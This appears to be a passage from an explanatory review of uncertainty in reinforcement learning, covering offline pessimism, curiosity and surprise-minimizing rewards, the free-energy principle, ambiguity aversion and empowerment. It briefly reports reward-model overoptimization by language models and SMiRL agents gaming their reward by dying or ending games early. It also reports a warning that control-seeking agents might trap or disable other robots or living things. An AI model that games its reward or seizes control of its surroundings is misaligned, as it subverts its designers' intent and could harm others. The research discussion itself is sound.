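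Researchers still use these methods, and recent work keeps the penalty but tries to apply it more selectively. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO's penalty for real robots. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a new kind of model, but its treatment of unfamiliar actions is equivalent to planning with a MOReL-style absorbing state. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) aims to reduce excessive pessimism by estimating values over several steps at a time, and reports consistently better D4RL results than existing single-step methods.

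Language models raise a similar problem. Developers often train a reward model on people's comparisons of answers, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The language model may find unusual answers that the reward model overrates, much as an agent exploits errors in a simulator. One pessimistic remedy is to train several reward models and use the lowest score. Thomas Coste and colleagues found in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) that this reduced the problem. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that using several models didn't eliminate it, because reward models often make the same mistakes. MOReL has the same weakness, because it treats an action as known when its models agree, even if they are all wrong in the same way.

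### Staying near the data

None of these penalties gives the agent a reason to learn more. Suppose an agent with the 1/√n penalty starts acting and adds each result to its data. It chooses the familiar action, and if that action keeps averaging 0.6, the action's score rises from 0.55 to about 0.56 after another 400 trials. The rare action's score stays at 0.30 because the agent never tries it. If the rare action would actually average 0.8, the agent gets 0.2 less per trial on average and never finds out, like the maxmin commuter who always takes the train.

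An agent that adds the term instead of subtracting it begins with the rare action. If further trials of that action average only 0.5, the agent needs about 55 of them before it switches to the familiar one. The pessimist avoids this run of generally poor results but learns nothing about the rare action, unless it has another source of information, such as the human mentor available to Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter's pessimistic agent.

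An agent that avoids uncertainty can still go beyond its dataset. Yu and colleagues gave MOPO recordings of a simulated cheetah learning to run, then changed the reward so that the cheetah had to jump as well. The best recorded attempt scored 1,809 under the new reward, while MOPO's policy averaged 4,017. The agent reached states that weren't in the recordings because its model seemed accurate enough there for the reward to outweigh the penalty for uncertainty. It went there for the reward, and would have gone more readily without the uncertainty.

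This doesn't show that pessimistic agents refuse information. Standard offline methods produce a fixed policy, which responds to the agent's current situation but not to what the agent has learned since training. New information can't improve the agent's choices under such a policy, so it would be worth nothing even to a Bayesian agent.

### When pessimism isn't the best rule

Pessimism doesn't have a better worst-case guarantee than the alternatives in a simple bandit problem. Xiao and colleagues studied rules that score each action by

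average payoff + α / √n

A negative α makes the rule pessimistic, a positive α makes it optimistic, and zero gives the greedy rule, which takes each average at face value. For a wide range of α, all these rules provably have the same upper limit on their loss. This limit shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of times the least-tried action was tried. No rule can improve on it by more than a logarithmic factor.

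Each rule fails in different cases. The pessimist loses 0.2 by avoiding the rare action if it really yields 0.8, and the greedy and optimistic agents lose 0.2 by choosing it if it yields 0.4. Xiao and colleagues prove that any rule that does as well as possible in one problem does far worse than necessary in another.

There are still reasons to prefer pessimism. It works well if the data contain plenty of trials of at least one good action, whereas optimism needs plenty of trials of all the bad ones. When there are many actions, pessimism's requirement is easier to meet. In simulations with randomly chosen gaps in the data, each approach did better about half the time with two actions, but pessimism did better in nearly every problem with many. Real datasets often come from people or machines that were already trying to do well, which should favour pessimism further.

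Xiao and colleagues also give a criterion by which pessimism is nearly optimal and the other two rules are not. It divides an agent's loss by how hard it would be to estimate the value of the best action. Large losses therefore count for less when the data contain few trials of the best action, which is when pessimism does badly. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) shows that an agent that aims instead to maximize average reward under a given prior should choose the action with the highest expected reward after updating on the data, without any further penalty. The case for pessimism thus depends on how the data were collected and which failures the designer most wants to prevent.

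### Policies that adapt after training

Greedy, pessimistic and optimistic offline agents are usually limited by choosing a fixed policy in advance. *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent in a room with four doors, only one of which is unlocked. Suppose the agent estimates that the doors have chances of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of being unlocked. A fixed policy that picks the most likely door keeps pulling on it and gets out only 40 percent of the time. More pessimism wouldn't help, but an agent that tries an untried door after each failure always gets out within four tries.

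Ghosh and colleagues treat the dataset as leaving several possible worlds open. The agent begins with a probability for each world and updates it during use. Its policy depends on its current situation and on how much each world's probability has changed since training:

b(world) = P(world | data and new observations) / P(world | data)

"Offline RL Policies Should Be Trained to Be Adaptive" proves that the policy with the highest expected reward generally has to adapt to what the agent sees as it acts, and that the best fixed policy can do much worse. In practice the agent doesn't need a full list of the worlds that could have produced its data. It trains an ensemble of value functions and gives more weight to those that fit what it sees.

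They also describe a driver whose data mostly come from main roads. Suppose the main road takes 30 minutes, and a side street is equally likely to be clear, which takes 20 minutes, or blocked, which takes 60. Always taking the side street averages 40 minutes, so a fixed policy should keep to the main road. But if the driver can turn back when the street is blocked and arrive in 35 minutes, trying the side street averages 27.5. The uncertainty is the same, but now the driver can act on what it learns.

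*From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when an agent will keep improving through experience, designers should aim for a policy that is flexible enough to adapt, even if a more rigid one would be safer at first.

A cautious agent that can adapt may still choose not to. Trying the side street is worthwhile only if its chance of being clear is above one third. A maxmin driver who thinks the chance could be as low as 20 percent calculates a worst-case expected time of 32 minutes and therefore stays on the main road.

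## Does an agent rewarded for avoiding surprise explore or hide?

The maxmin driver avoided the side street because of what it might do to the journey time. In all the examples so far, uncertainty has mattered to the agent only through its effect on some other payoff. Designers of learning machines can also make uncertainty part of the payoff. They do this with an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes from its own predictions or beliefs rather than from success at a task. The usual method, as Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022) explain in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, is to add the two kinds of reward together:

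reward = α × intrinsic reward + β × task reward

If β is zero, the agent has no task and does whatever the intrinsic reward favours. A curious agent is rewarded for meeting things it can't yet predict, so it ought to explore. An agent that minimizes surprise is rewarded for meeting what it already expects, and might either put its surroundings in order or find a quiet corner and stay there.

### Formulas for curiosity and familiarity

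Suppose an agent acts and reaches a new state s′, to which its model had given probability P(s′). *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Achiam and Sastry, 2017) discusses several curiosity rewards based on such a model, and other researchers have rewarded disagreement between several models. A surprise-minimizing agent instead uses a model p of the states it has been visiting and earns more reward for reaching the common ones. A coin the agent already knows to be fair shows how these rewards differ.

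| What the reward pays for | Formula | Average reward per toss of the fair coin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction error | distance between s′ and the predicted state | always above 0 |
| Surprise | −log P(s′) | 1 bit |
| Disagreement | variance of several models' predictions of s′ | 0 |
| Learning progress | log P_new(s′) − log P_old(s′) | 0 |
| Bayesian surprise | relative entropy between the agent's beliefs about models after and before | 0 |
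| Familiarity | log p(s′) | −1 bit |

Rewards based on prediction error or surprise respond to risk as well as ambiguity, so an agent keeps getting rewarded for flipping a coin even after it has learned the odds. Rewards based on disagreement, learning progress or Bayesian surprise last only while the agent still has something to learn about the odds. MOReL, a pessimistic offline method, penalizes disagreement between models, so an agent rewarded for disagreement seeks out the actions that a MOReL agent avoids.

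### SMiRL

In *SMiRL* (surprise minimizing reinforcement learning), Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) built an agent whose intrinsic reward is familiarity. The agent plays in episodes, such as single games, and starts each one with an empty record of states. After every step, it adds the new state and refits a simple probability model p to the whole record. Its reward for the next state is log p of that state.

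The agent's policy takes in the model's parameters as well as the current state, so the agent can plan for how its actions will change what counts as familiar. Berseth and colleagues give the example of a robot in changeable weather. Building a shelter is unfamiliar, but conditions inside then stay the same for the rest of the episode.

In their version of Tetris, the board has 40 cells, and the model records how often each cell has been full. Suppose every cell has been full 10 percent of the time. Each empty cell adds log₂ 0.9, or −0.15, to the reward, and each full cell adds log₂ 0.1, or −3.3. An empty board scores about −6 and a board with ten full cells about −38, so the agent gets more reward by clearing rows.

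After training, SMiRL played Tetris almost perfectly without being rewarded for its score. It did as well as an agent that Berseth and colleagues trained directly to avoid losing. Two curiosity methods got worse with training because they built ever more varied patterns of blocks instead of clearing them. In two scenarios from the shooting game *Doom*, SMiRL learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself against the ground, and another learned to stay on a pedestal while objects hit it. Because there are many different ways to fall, humanoids trained with curiosity methods jumped off the cliff and the pedestal.

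Agents trained with SMiRL sometimes needed a curiosity bonus to find the most predictable states. In a simulated haunted house, enemies chased the agent until it reached a safe room, and the doors on the way moved between episodes. With SMiRL alone, the agent didn't explore enough to find the room. With an added bonus for visiting new places, it learned to search for the doors, which meant more surprise early in the episode but much less later. The two rewards don't cancel out, because curiosity methods measure novelty against all the agent's past training, while SMiRL measures surprise within one episode.

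Berseth and colleagues had to prevent the agent from avoiding surprise by losing early. In *Doom*, it learned to die as soon as possible because a new game returned it to a familiar starting position, so they made the character invulnerable during training. In *Tetris*, it could end the game early by stacking pieces in a single tower, so they made the episode continue with a fresh board after each loss. The results therefore show that avoiding surprise leads to skilful play when the agent can't escape by losing, but not that it makes an agent try to survive. The humanoid results depend less on such measures, since the agents on the cliff and the pedestal learned to avoid falls whether or not a fall ended the episode.

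### Why the surroundings matter

Berseth and colleagues chose these environments because they are unstable, meaning that disruptive things happen even if the agent does nothing. Suppose a butterfly moves at random among 16 squares, which adds 4 bits of surprise at every step. Catching it takes ten steps through unfamiliar positions, which add 2 bits each, or 20 bits in total. Every step after the catch has 4 bits less surprise, so the chase reduces total surprise if more than five steps remain. Without a butterfly, the same walk only adds surprise, so the agent does best to stand still.

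Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) simulated both situations in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*. A surprise-minimizing agent caught butterflies in one simulation but stood still in the other, a maze where nothing moved. A surprise-maximizing agent explored the maze and found the goal, but it left the butterflies alone because catching them would have made the scene less varied.

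Berseth and colleagues measured how unstable an environment is by comparing the variety of states that each kind of agent visited with the variety under random actions. In Tetris, curiosity raised entropy (average surprise), their measure of variety, by only 1.5, while SMiRL lowered it by 11.9. Random play already fills the board with disorder, so an agent can reduce disorder much more than it can increase it. In the Atari game *Berzerk*, curiosity raised entropy by 17.2 and SMiRL lowered it by only 2.9. Berseth and colleagues expected SMiRL to do poorly in most Atari games for this reason. Many standard test environments are stable, so which reward looks more intelligent can depend on the choice of test.

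### The dark room and the noisy television

An agent rewarded for avoiding surprise can fail by going into a dark, empty room and staying there. An agent rewarded for seeking surprise can fail by sitting in front of a television showing random static, because it will never learn to predict the next picture. In both cases the agent stops learning about the rest of the world while its reward stays high.

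Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*, give a formula that shows how strong the pull of the television can be. Suppose an agent tries to make its observations as varied as possible. If h is the randomness of the observations in a given state, measured in natural logarithms, the best share of time to spend there is

share of time = e^h / (sum of e^h over all states)

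An agent that seeks the most varied views can choose among four rooms. Three are dark, each with one unchanging view, and the fourth has a television that shows 16 equally likely pictures. The agent gets the most variety by seeing all 19 possible views equally often, so it spends 16/19 of its time, or 84 percent, watching television.

Fickinger and colleagues tested agents in four-room simulations of this kind, with some rooms empty and others full of randomly flashing lights. The lights distracted a curious agent that sought prediction errors. The SMiRL agent stayed in the empty rooms or turned to face a wall.

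### Paying for learning instead of noise

One remedy for the noisy television is to reward the agent only for what it can learn. Once the agent knows that all 16 pictures are equally likely, another picture brings no learning progress, and a set of well-trained models will agree about the odds. This also makes curiosity more like a taste for ambiguity, since the agent seeks out unknown odds and loses interest once it knows them.

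The remedy is hard to apply because, as Fickinger and colleagues point out, estimating what a large neural network doesn't know is itself an unsolved problem. In Achiam and Sastry's experiments on simulated robots with rare task rewards, rewarding learning progress did worse than rewarding surprise, though it is better in theory. Agents without any intrinsic reward had a median score of zero on all five tasks. Rewarding surprise worked well on all five, while rewarding learning progress succeeded on two and faltered on two others. On one of those, the agent's model stopped improving so early that its intrinsic reward was zero throughout. However, these simulations contained no randomness, so they had no equivalent of a television to distract an agent that sought surprise. Achiam and Sastry argue that such distraction may not matter if the agent finds the task reward before it has learned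 everything predictable.

### Two policies in one body

Fickinger and colleagues tried to fix both failures by having two policies take turns controlling the same agent. During its turn, the Control policy receives the log probability of each observation as reward, much like SMiRL. The Explore policy receives the negative of Control's reward on the following turn. Explore gains nothing by watching the television if Control can walk away from it, so it has to leave the agent somewhere from which Control can't easily return to predictable observations.

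The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, this contest takes the agent within T steps of every possible state. Every state must have a dark room (a state whose observations contain as little noise as possible) T steps away, and the agent must be able to travel reliably in both directions. If Control can always reach such a room, noise no longer helps Explore, which does better by taking the agent to many different places. These assumptions fail in environments where there is no dark room to reach or no way back from one.

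In the four-room simulations, the combined agent visited every room during training. Control first learned to go to a dark room, and Explore learned to take the agent back to the flashing lights. Control then learned to pick up a key and lock the door, which made it harder for Explore to return. An agent that only avoided surprise would have stayed in the dark room. The combined agent learned to act on its surroundings because Explore kept disturbing it, as falling blocks do in Tetris.

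### Switching between seeking and avoiding surprise

Hugessen and colleagues used a single policy that switches between the two rewards. Before each episode, a bandit algorithm with an optimistic score like UCB1's chooses whether to reward surprise or familiarity. At the end, the choice receives a score that doesn't depend on the task:

score = |entropy of the agent's states − entropy under random actions| / entropy under random actions

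If random actions give an entropy of 50, avoiding surprise lowers it to 30, and seeking surprise raises it to 55, then avoiding surprise scores 0.4 and seeking it scores 0.1. The algorithm will usually reward familiarity in this case. The reasoning is that random actions don't respond to anything, so a large difference in either direction means that the agent is controlling what happens.

The adaptive agent learned to seek surprise in the maze and avoid it in Tetris. On a large map with butterflies, it also learned to avoid surprise and caught more than half of them. On a small map, where the two rewards changed the entropy by about the same amount, it settled on seeking surprise and avoided the butterflies, although random movement caught most of them. The agent is scored on how much it changes the entropy, which doesn't always lead to behavior a designer would find useful.

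Results in Atari games were also mixed. In simplified versions of *Freeway* and *Breakout*, the adaptive agent did about as well as one rewarded with the game's score. In *Seaquest* and *Space Invaders*, agents that played for the score had about the same entropy as agents that acted at random, so controlling entropy did not guide the agent toward good play.

Agents rewarded only for avoiding surprise have had contradictory results in the original *Freeway*, where the player crosses a busy road. Fickinger and colleagues found that SMiRL performed best, and explained that avoiding surprise kept the player from being hit. Hugessen and colleagues found that a similar agent scored nothing. Standing on the pavement also avoids cars, so whether such an agent ever crosses probably depends on details of its training as well as the reward.

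### The free-energy principle and its reply to the dark room

The dark room is also an objection to a theory of the brain. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle holds that living things act so as to keep their average surprise low over the long run. Active inference is the account of perception and action built on it. The agent usually can't calculate its surprise directly, because that would mean considering every hidden state s that could have produced an observation o. It minimizes an upper bound instead, called variational free energy, which *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025) writes as

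F = R(q(s) ‖ p(s | o)) − log p(o)

R is the relative entropy from the multiplier model, and q is the agent's current belief about the hidden state. The first term is the gap between that belief and the correct one, and the second is the surprise. Perception shrinks the gap by improving the belief, while action can reduce the surprise by changing what the agent observes.

Critics ask why animals that avoid surprise don't sit in dark rooms. Friston and his collaborators reply that surprise depends on the agent's model of itself. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) distinguishes H[S], the entropy of the states an agent visits, from H[S|m], its long-run surprise given its model m. The model includes expectations from evolution and experience, such as having enough sugar in the blood. A dark room is therefore surprising to most animals, although *Free-energy minimization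 in joint agent-environment systems* (2018) allows that a bat might expect to be in one.

Suppose an animal acts to minimize its average surprise, and its model gives a 90 percent probability to being fed. If it stays in the room, it will certainly be hungry, which has a surprise of log₂(1/0.1), or 3.3 bits. If it leaves, it has a 60 percent chance of finding food, and its average surprise is 1.4 bits, so it leaves. But if its model gives a 90 percent probability to being hungry, its surprise is 0.15 bits if it stays and 2.1 bits on average if it leaves, so it stays until it starves.

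SMiRL lacks such expectations because it begins each episode with an empty record. Berseth and colleagues also filled the record beforehand with Tetris boards they chose, such as a checkerboard, and the agent arranged its blocks to resemble them. So an agent that avoids surprise can pursue almost any goal if someone writes the goal into its expectations. Berseth and colleagues note that many active-inference agents encode their task reward this way.

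### The critics' answer

Psychologists Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone think this flexibility is a weakness. In *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), they argue that the reply is either false or trivially true. It is false if people have no predictions about how long they linger in dark rooms. It is trivially true if theorists may add such predictions whenever they need them, because they can then explain anything. They could say that people dance because they predict that they won't stand still, and give to charity because they predict that they will be generous. Sun and Firestone compare this with the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing.

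Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism* (2020), answer that organisms need optimistic predictions to act. An animal in a famine keeps predicting normal blood sugar, and the growing error drives it to look for food. The animal holds some of these predictions more firmly than others, and learns many of them from experience. Once a theorist specifies an organism's body, surroundings and initial expectations, its behaviour must follow, so the theory can be tested.

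Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), respond by imagining a room where a drip feed and a thermostat meet every bodily expectation. People would still want to leave. They also argue that a prediction counts as optimistic only if the agent desires what it predicts, so the theory still relies on desires. Pessimistic predictions are a further problem, because someone who expects to drink too much at a party may ask friends to stop them, whereas an agent that acts to fulfil its predictions ought to drink more.

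The example of the starving animal supports much of this criticism. Whether the animal left the room depended entirely on whether its model gave a 90 percent probability to being fed or to being hungry. That probability played the role that a desire for food plays in ordinary explanations. Van de Cruys and colleagues are right that the theory becomes testable if someone can measure the expectations independently. But we can't predict whether an agent will explore or hide just from knowing that it minimizes surprise.

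### Leaving the room to learn

A separate reply doesn't rely on optimism. Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences* (2020), argue that an agent that wants to avoid surprise in the long run has to learn about the world now. Active-inference agents choose actions by their expected free energy, G, for which a common formula is

G = −(expected information gain about hidden states) − E[log p(o)]

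Here p(o) represents the observations that the agent expects or prefers. Because the agent minimizes G, it will leave the dark room for somewhere more surprising if it expects to learn enough there.

Sun and Firestone object that Seth and colleagues don't specify how far ahead the agent looks. They add that people replay favourite songs and dying patients seek out new experiences, although neither can do much to improve long-term prediction. The mathematics is also less settled than Seth and colleagues suggest when they say in their reply that the information term arises naturally from the theory. Three of them, Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley, argued the same year in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* that the most natural way to extend free energy into the future discourages exploration. On that view, these agents explore because theorists chose a formula that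 rewards it.

### A different meaning of "ambiguity"

The same expected free energy can also be written as

G = R(q(o) ‖ p(o)) + E[H(o | s)]

where q(o) gives the observations that the agent predicts if it takes the action. Active-inference researchers call the first term risk and the second ambiguity. Their "ambiguity" is the average noise in observations when the hidden state is known. It isn't uncertainty about probabilities, and an agent that minimizes it isn't ambiguity-averse in Ellsberg's sense.

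The two meanings of "ambiguity" can lead to opposite choices between Ellsberg's urns. Suppose Urn I is either all red or all black, and the agent thinks these equally likely. Urn II holds 50 balls of each colour. Anyone who knew what was in Urn I could predict every draw, so it has no "ambiguity" in the active-inference sense, while Urn II has one bit. An active-inference agent predicts even odds of red from either urn, so the "risk" terms are equal and it chooses Urn I for its lower "ambiguity". A surprise-minimizing agent that must draw repeatedly from one urn, putting the ball back each time, would also choose Urn I. The first draw from either urn carries one bit of surprise, but later draws carry none from Urn I and one bit each from Urn II. A maxmin agent that considers both compositions of Urn I possible and must make a single bet on red would choose Urn II, as most of Ellsberg's respondents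 did.

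## When does reducing uncertainty mean taking control of the surroundings?

People can't always escape a risk by choosing something else. A homeowner who doesn't know how common burglary is in the area still has to live somewhere. But the owner can buy an alarm, which makes a burglary less likely, or a safe, which makes one less costly. Since Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker's work in 1972, economists have called the alarm self-protection and the safe self-insurance. Self-protection is closer to control, because it changes how likely a loss is rather than how large it would be.

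### Alarms and safes

Snow (2011), in *Ambiguity aversion and the propensities for self-insurance and self-protection*, found that ambiguity aversion makes people spend more on both. Alary, Gollier and Treich (2012), in *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection*, agreed about self-insurance but gave conditions under which ambiguity aversion reduces self-protection. In their version of the smooth model, ambiguity aversion works like pessimism. When considering a small change, the agent behaves like an expected-utility maximizer who puts the probability of the loss at

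p̂ = E[p × φ′(U)] / E[φ′(U)]

Here p is a possible probability of the loss, U is the agent's expected utility if p is correct, and φ′ is the slope of φ, the curve that represents ambiguity aversion. E averages over the values of p that the agent considers possible. The curve is steepest where U is low, so the bad possibilities get extra weight, which makes p̂ higher than the average p.

Suppose a homeowner has $100, a burglary would cost $75, and utility is the square root of final wealth. The chance of a burglary is either 20 or 40 percent, and the two are equally likely. An owner who is neutral towards ambiguity uses the average, 30 percent. The smooth model turns into the maxmin rule when aversion is extreme, so an extremely averse owner uses 40 percent. These are the most that each owner would pay for different kinds of protection, to the nearest 10 cents:

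| Protection | Chance of burglary afterwards | Neutral owner | Averse owner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe that cuts the loss to $51 | 20% or 40% | $10.20 | $12.90 |
| Alarm that removes 10 percentage points | 10% or 30% | $8.00 | $7.30 |
| Alarm that removes a third of the chance | 13% or 27% | $8.00 | $9.90 |
| Alarm that works only in the safer case | 0% or 40% | $8.00 | $0 |
| Complete protection | 0% | $27.80 | $36.00 |

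All three alarms reduce the average chance of a burglary to 20 percent, so the neutral owner values them equally. The averse owner doesn't. The alarm that removes 10 percentage points satisfies Alary and colleagues' main condition, which is that protection lowers every possible probability by the same amount. Its benefit is then the same for both owners, but its cost is not. An owner pays for the alarm whether or not a burglary happens, and a dollar is worth twice as much to someone with $25 as to someone with $100. The averse owner thinks it more likely that the money will come out of the last $25. For a small reduction, the price per unit of probability is

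[u(no loss) − u(loss)] / [p̂ × u′(loss) + (1 − p̂) × u′(no loss)]

where u′ is the value of an extra dollar. Ambiguity aversion raises p̂, which raises the bottom of the fraction and leaves the top alone.

Snow assumed instead that protection lowers every possible probability by the same proportion. An alarm that cuts the probability of burglary by a third lowers it by 13 percentage points if burglary is common but only 7 if it is rare. The alarm therefore helps most in the case that worries an ambiguity-averse owner, and it narrows the range of possible probabilities. The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Alary and colleagues also show that ambiguity aversion reduces self-protection when the protection widens that range, as an alarm would if it deterred amateurs but not professionals.

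Alary and colleagues prove that ambiguity aversion always raises the amount people will pay to eliminate a risk, because eliminating the risk also eliminates the ambiguity. Unknown odds therefore make complete control more attractive, though they can make partial control less attractive.

The timing of the payment also matters. In *The impact of ambiguity and prudence on prevention decisions*, Berger (2015) studies protection that people pay for before they face the risk. If the homeowner pays for the alarm out of last year's income, the payment no longer makes a burglary more painful, and a 10-point reduction is worth the same to both owners. Berger derives plausible conditions under which ambiguity aversion then raises demand for both kinds of protection, mainly for cases where more protection doesn't increase ambiguity.

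An ambiguity-averse buyer can also overinsure. In one of Alary and colleagues' examples, a person with wealth of 3 might lose 0, 1 or 2, and the ambiguity is concentrated on the largest loss. The best policy pays 0.41 for a loss of 1 and 1.63 for a loss of 2, so the policyholder ends up richer after the larger loss than after the smaller one. The policy makes the unknown odds matter less without changing the chance of either loss.

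### Rewarding an agent for settled beliefs

The homeowner's goal is money, but Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) built learning agents whose only reward was intrinsic and came from their own beliefs. *Information is Power* calls the main method IC2, for "intrinsic control via information capture". The agent sees only part of its world, so it has to keep track of things it can't see, such as a goat that wanders out of view. An agent penalized for being unsure about the goat could follow it or build a fence, while an agent penalized only for surprising sights could look elsewhere.

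The agent updates its belief q about the hidden state z of the world at every step. Before each observation, it also makes a prediction p. The average of its beliefs since the episode began is q̄, which Rhinehart and colleagues call its latent visitation. If q̄ is concentrated on a few states, the agent has been sure about the world and the world has stayed much the same.

To see what each reward favours, suppose a particle jumps at random among four squares at every step. The agent can hide in an empty room, watch the particle, or stop it permanently. If the agent's beliefs are exact, its average reward per step, in bits, eventually settles at these values:

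| Reward | Formula | Hide | Watch | Stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar observations (SMiRL) | log of how common the observation has been | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Certainty (low belief entropy) | E[log q(z)] | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Information gain | E[log q(z) − log p(z)] | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Niche creation (low visitation entropy) | E[log q̄(z)] | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| IC2 | E[log q̄(z) − log q(z)] | 0 | −2 | 0 |
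| Niche creation plus information gain | sum of the two formulas | −2 | 0 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for familiar observations does as well by hiding as by stopping the particle, and hiding is usually easier. An agent rewarded for certainty has to know where the particle is, but it can do that by watching. An agent rewarded for information gain needs the particle to keep moving, because it learns nothing by looking at a particle it has already stopped. Niche creation is the only reward in the table that favours stopping the particle over both hiding and watching, because it penalizes the agent for not knowing where the particle is and also for knowing that the particle keeps moving.

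IC2 is the niche creation reward plus a bonus for being uncertain, which Rhinehart and colleagues included to encourage exploration. But in this idealized case the bonus exactly cancels the penalty for ignorance, so an agent that never looks at the particle does as well as one that stops it.

### Watching, hiding and stopping

Rhinehart and colleagues tested the rewards in three simulated environments. TwoRoom is a flat grid with an empty room and a busy one, where particles move around until the agent "tags" them. The smaller version has two particles and the larger one has five, and the agent sees only the squares near it. In a *Doom* scenario, the agent stands in the middle of a circular arena and can turn or shoot as monsters approach. The third environment is a large 3D room with a bouncing box. The agent can freeze the box if it gets close enough, or trap it against a wall.

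They trained three agents with each method and ran each agent 50 times. For comparison, they also tested random actions, SMiRL, and a method that seeks empowerment (a measure of an agent's influence over its future). To estimate how much control was possible, they tested "oracle" agents, which used information hidden from the others.

Agents rewarded for information gain found the moving objects and watched them, but generally didn't interfere. SMiRL agents tended to hide. IC2 agents found the objects and stopped them, and in several environments they performed nearly as well as the oracle. Agents rewarded for the sum of niche creation and information gain also performed well overall.

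In the *Doom* scenario, the information-gain agent turned until a monster was close, then kept it in view because the monster's movements were hard to predict. The IC2 agent kept turning in one direction and reliably shot monsters. The niche-creation agent shot the monsters it could see at the start, then swung its view back and forth over the cleared area, in effect making its own dark room.

In the 3D room, IC2 agents usually froze the box. Agents with the combined reward instead pinned it against a wall, where it kept bouncing between the wall and the agent. Rhinehart and colleagues suggest that a box that could still move a little kept providing information gain. This fits the table, where watching and stopping earn the same combined reward. The combined agent also behaved much like the information-gain agent in *Doom*.

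IC2's success is harder to explain from its formula, since hiding should have been just as good if the agents' beliefs were exact. The beliefs were approximate, which may explain the result. Each came from five sampled guesses about the hidden state, so beliefs about an unseen object probably shifted from step to step even when the agent learned nothing. IC2 penalizes such shifts, and stopping the object would end them. The experiment didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, a better model of the world could make IC2 agents more likely to hide.

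### Knowing what there is to control

None of these rewards gives an agent a reason to stop something it doesn't know exists. If its model doesn't include a goat, for example, it has no uncertainty about the goat's location to reduce. Rhinehart and colleagues therefore trained a separate exploration policy and rewarded it for going where several world models' predictions differed. This policy encountered the moving objects and collected data that improved the model. The control policy used the improved model but didn't learn directly from the data.

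So the agents that stopped the objects depended on a curious partner. Similarly, in the haunted house, SMiRL needed a curiosity bonus to find the safe room. Without exploration, an agent that dislikes uncertainty may have very little uncertainty to reduce, because it has never found out how much is happening around it.

### How much the toy worlds prove

The experiments show that a dislike of uncertainty can lead an agent to take control even when it has no other goal, but not that it usually will. Rhinehart and colleagues chose environments with moving things that the agent could affect, and each included a simple way to stop or remove them. Freezing a particle had no downside. If the goat's owner objected to the fence, or building it took a year, watching or hiding might be the better choice. The 150 runs per method also came from only three trained agents, so they are weak evidence of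 how often training would produce the same behaviour.

The link with ambiguity aversion is loose too. Niche creation, like SMiRL's reward, penalizes known odds as well as unknown ones.

Rhinehart and colleagues warn that if several robots with these rewards shared an environment outside a simulation, each would probably learn to trap or disable the others, because other robots are hard to predict. They add that an agent placed among living things might trap or destroy them, unless it estimated that cooperating would do more to prevent future uncertainty. The experiments didn't test these predictions.

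There seems to be no direct replication. The closest later work is the adaptive agent that Hugessen and colleagues built, but its reward depended on the states it visited rather than on beliefs about hidden states.

*Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026), a working draft, explains more generally why learning and control can substitute for each other. An agent can predict something perfectly either by finding out the hidden facts that determine it or by overwriting them. Suppose 20 switches are in unknown positions and the agent has to predict how they will be set tomorrow. It can inspect them all and remember the result, which takes 20 bits of memory. Or it can turn them all off and remember only that it did so, without ever learning how they were set before.

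Csaky proves that an agent can identify everything about its world without being able to change anything, or control a great deal while learning nothing about what is hidden. For example, a robot that can operate a light switch may have no information about whether a latch is closed. Learning and control can also compete for limited capacity. If everything that passes between an agent and its world has to fit through a 10-bit channel, an agent that uses 7 bits to influence the world has at most 3 left for evidence that changes what it does.

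### Keeping options open

Freezing the box reduces uncertainty, but it also leaves the agent with fewer things it can do. Empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed in 2005, measures control by how many different futures an agent can reliably choose between:

empowerment = max over p(a) of [H(S′) − H(S′ | A)]

S′ is the future state, A is the agent's action, and H is entropy. The maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. As *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the first term favours varied futures, and the second penalizes futures that remain unpredictable once the action is known. An agent whose actions don't affect the future state has zero empowerment. An agent with a dial that can reliably set the heating to any of eight temperatures has log₂ 8, or 3 bits.

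An agent that only wants a steady temperature could choose a setting and weld the dial in place. Its reward from niche creation would stay the same, but its empowerment would fall from 3 bits to zero. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) distinguishes potential empowerment, the most influence an agent could have from where it is, from effective empowerment, the influence it has through its actual behaviour. If the agent left the dial working but never touched it, it would have 3 bits of potential empowerment and zero effective empowerment.

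An agent that seeks empowerment still has some reason to make the world more predictable. A switch that always works provides 1 bit of empowerment, but one that does the opposite 10 percent of the time provides only 0.53 bits, so the agent would gain by repairing it. As *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) notes, an agent can become more empowered by changing itself or its environment as well as by moving somewhere better. But it has no reason to reduce noise that doesn't interfere with its own choices. A particle bouncing around in another room adds equally to both terms of the formula, so its effect cancels out. Once the agent is close enough to stop the particle, it can choose whether to do so, and stopping it permanently would remove that choice.

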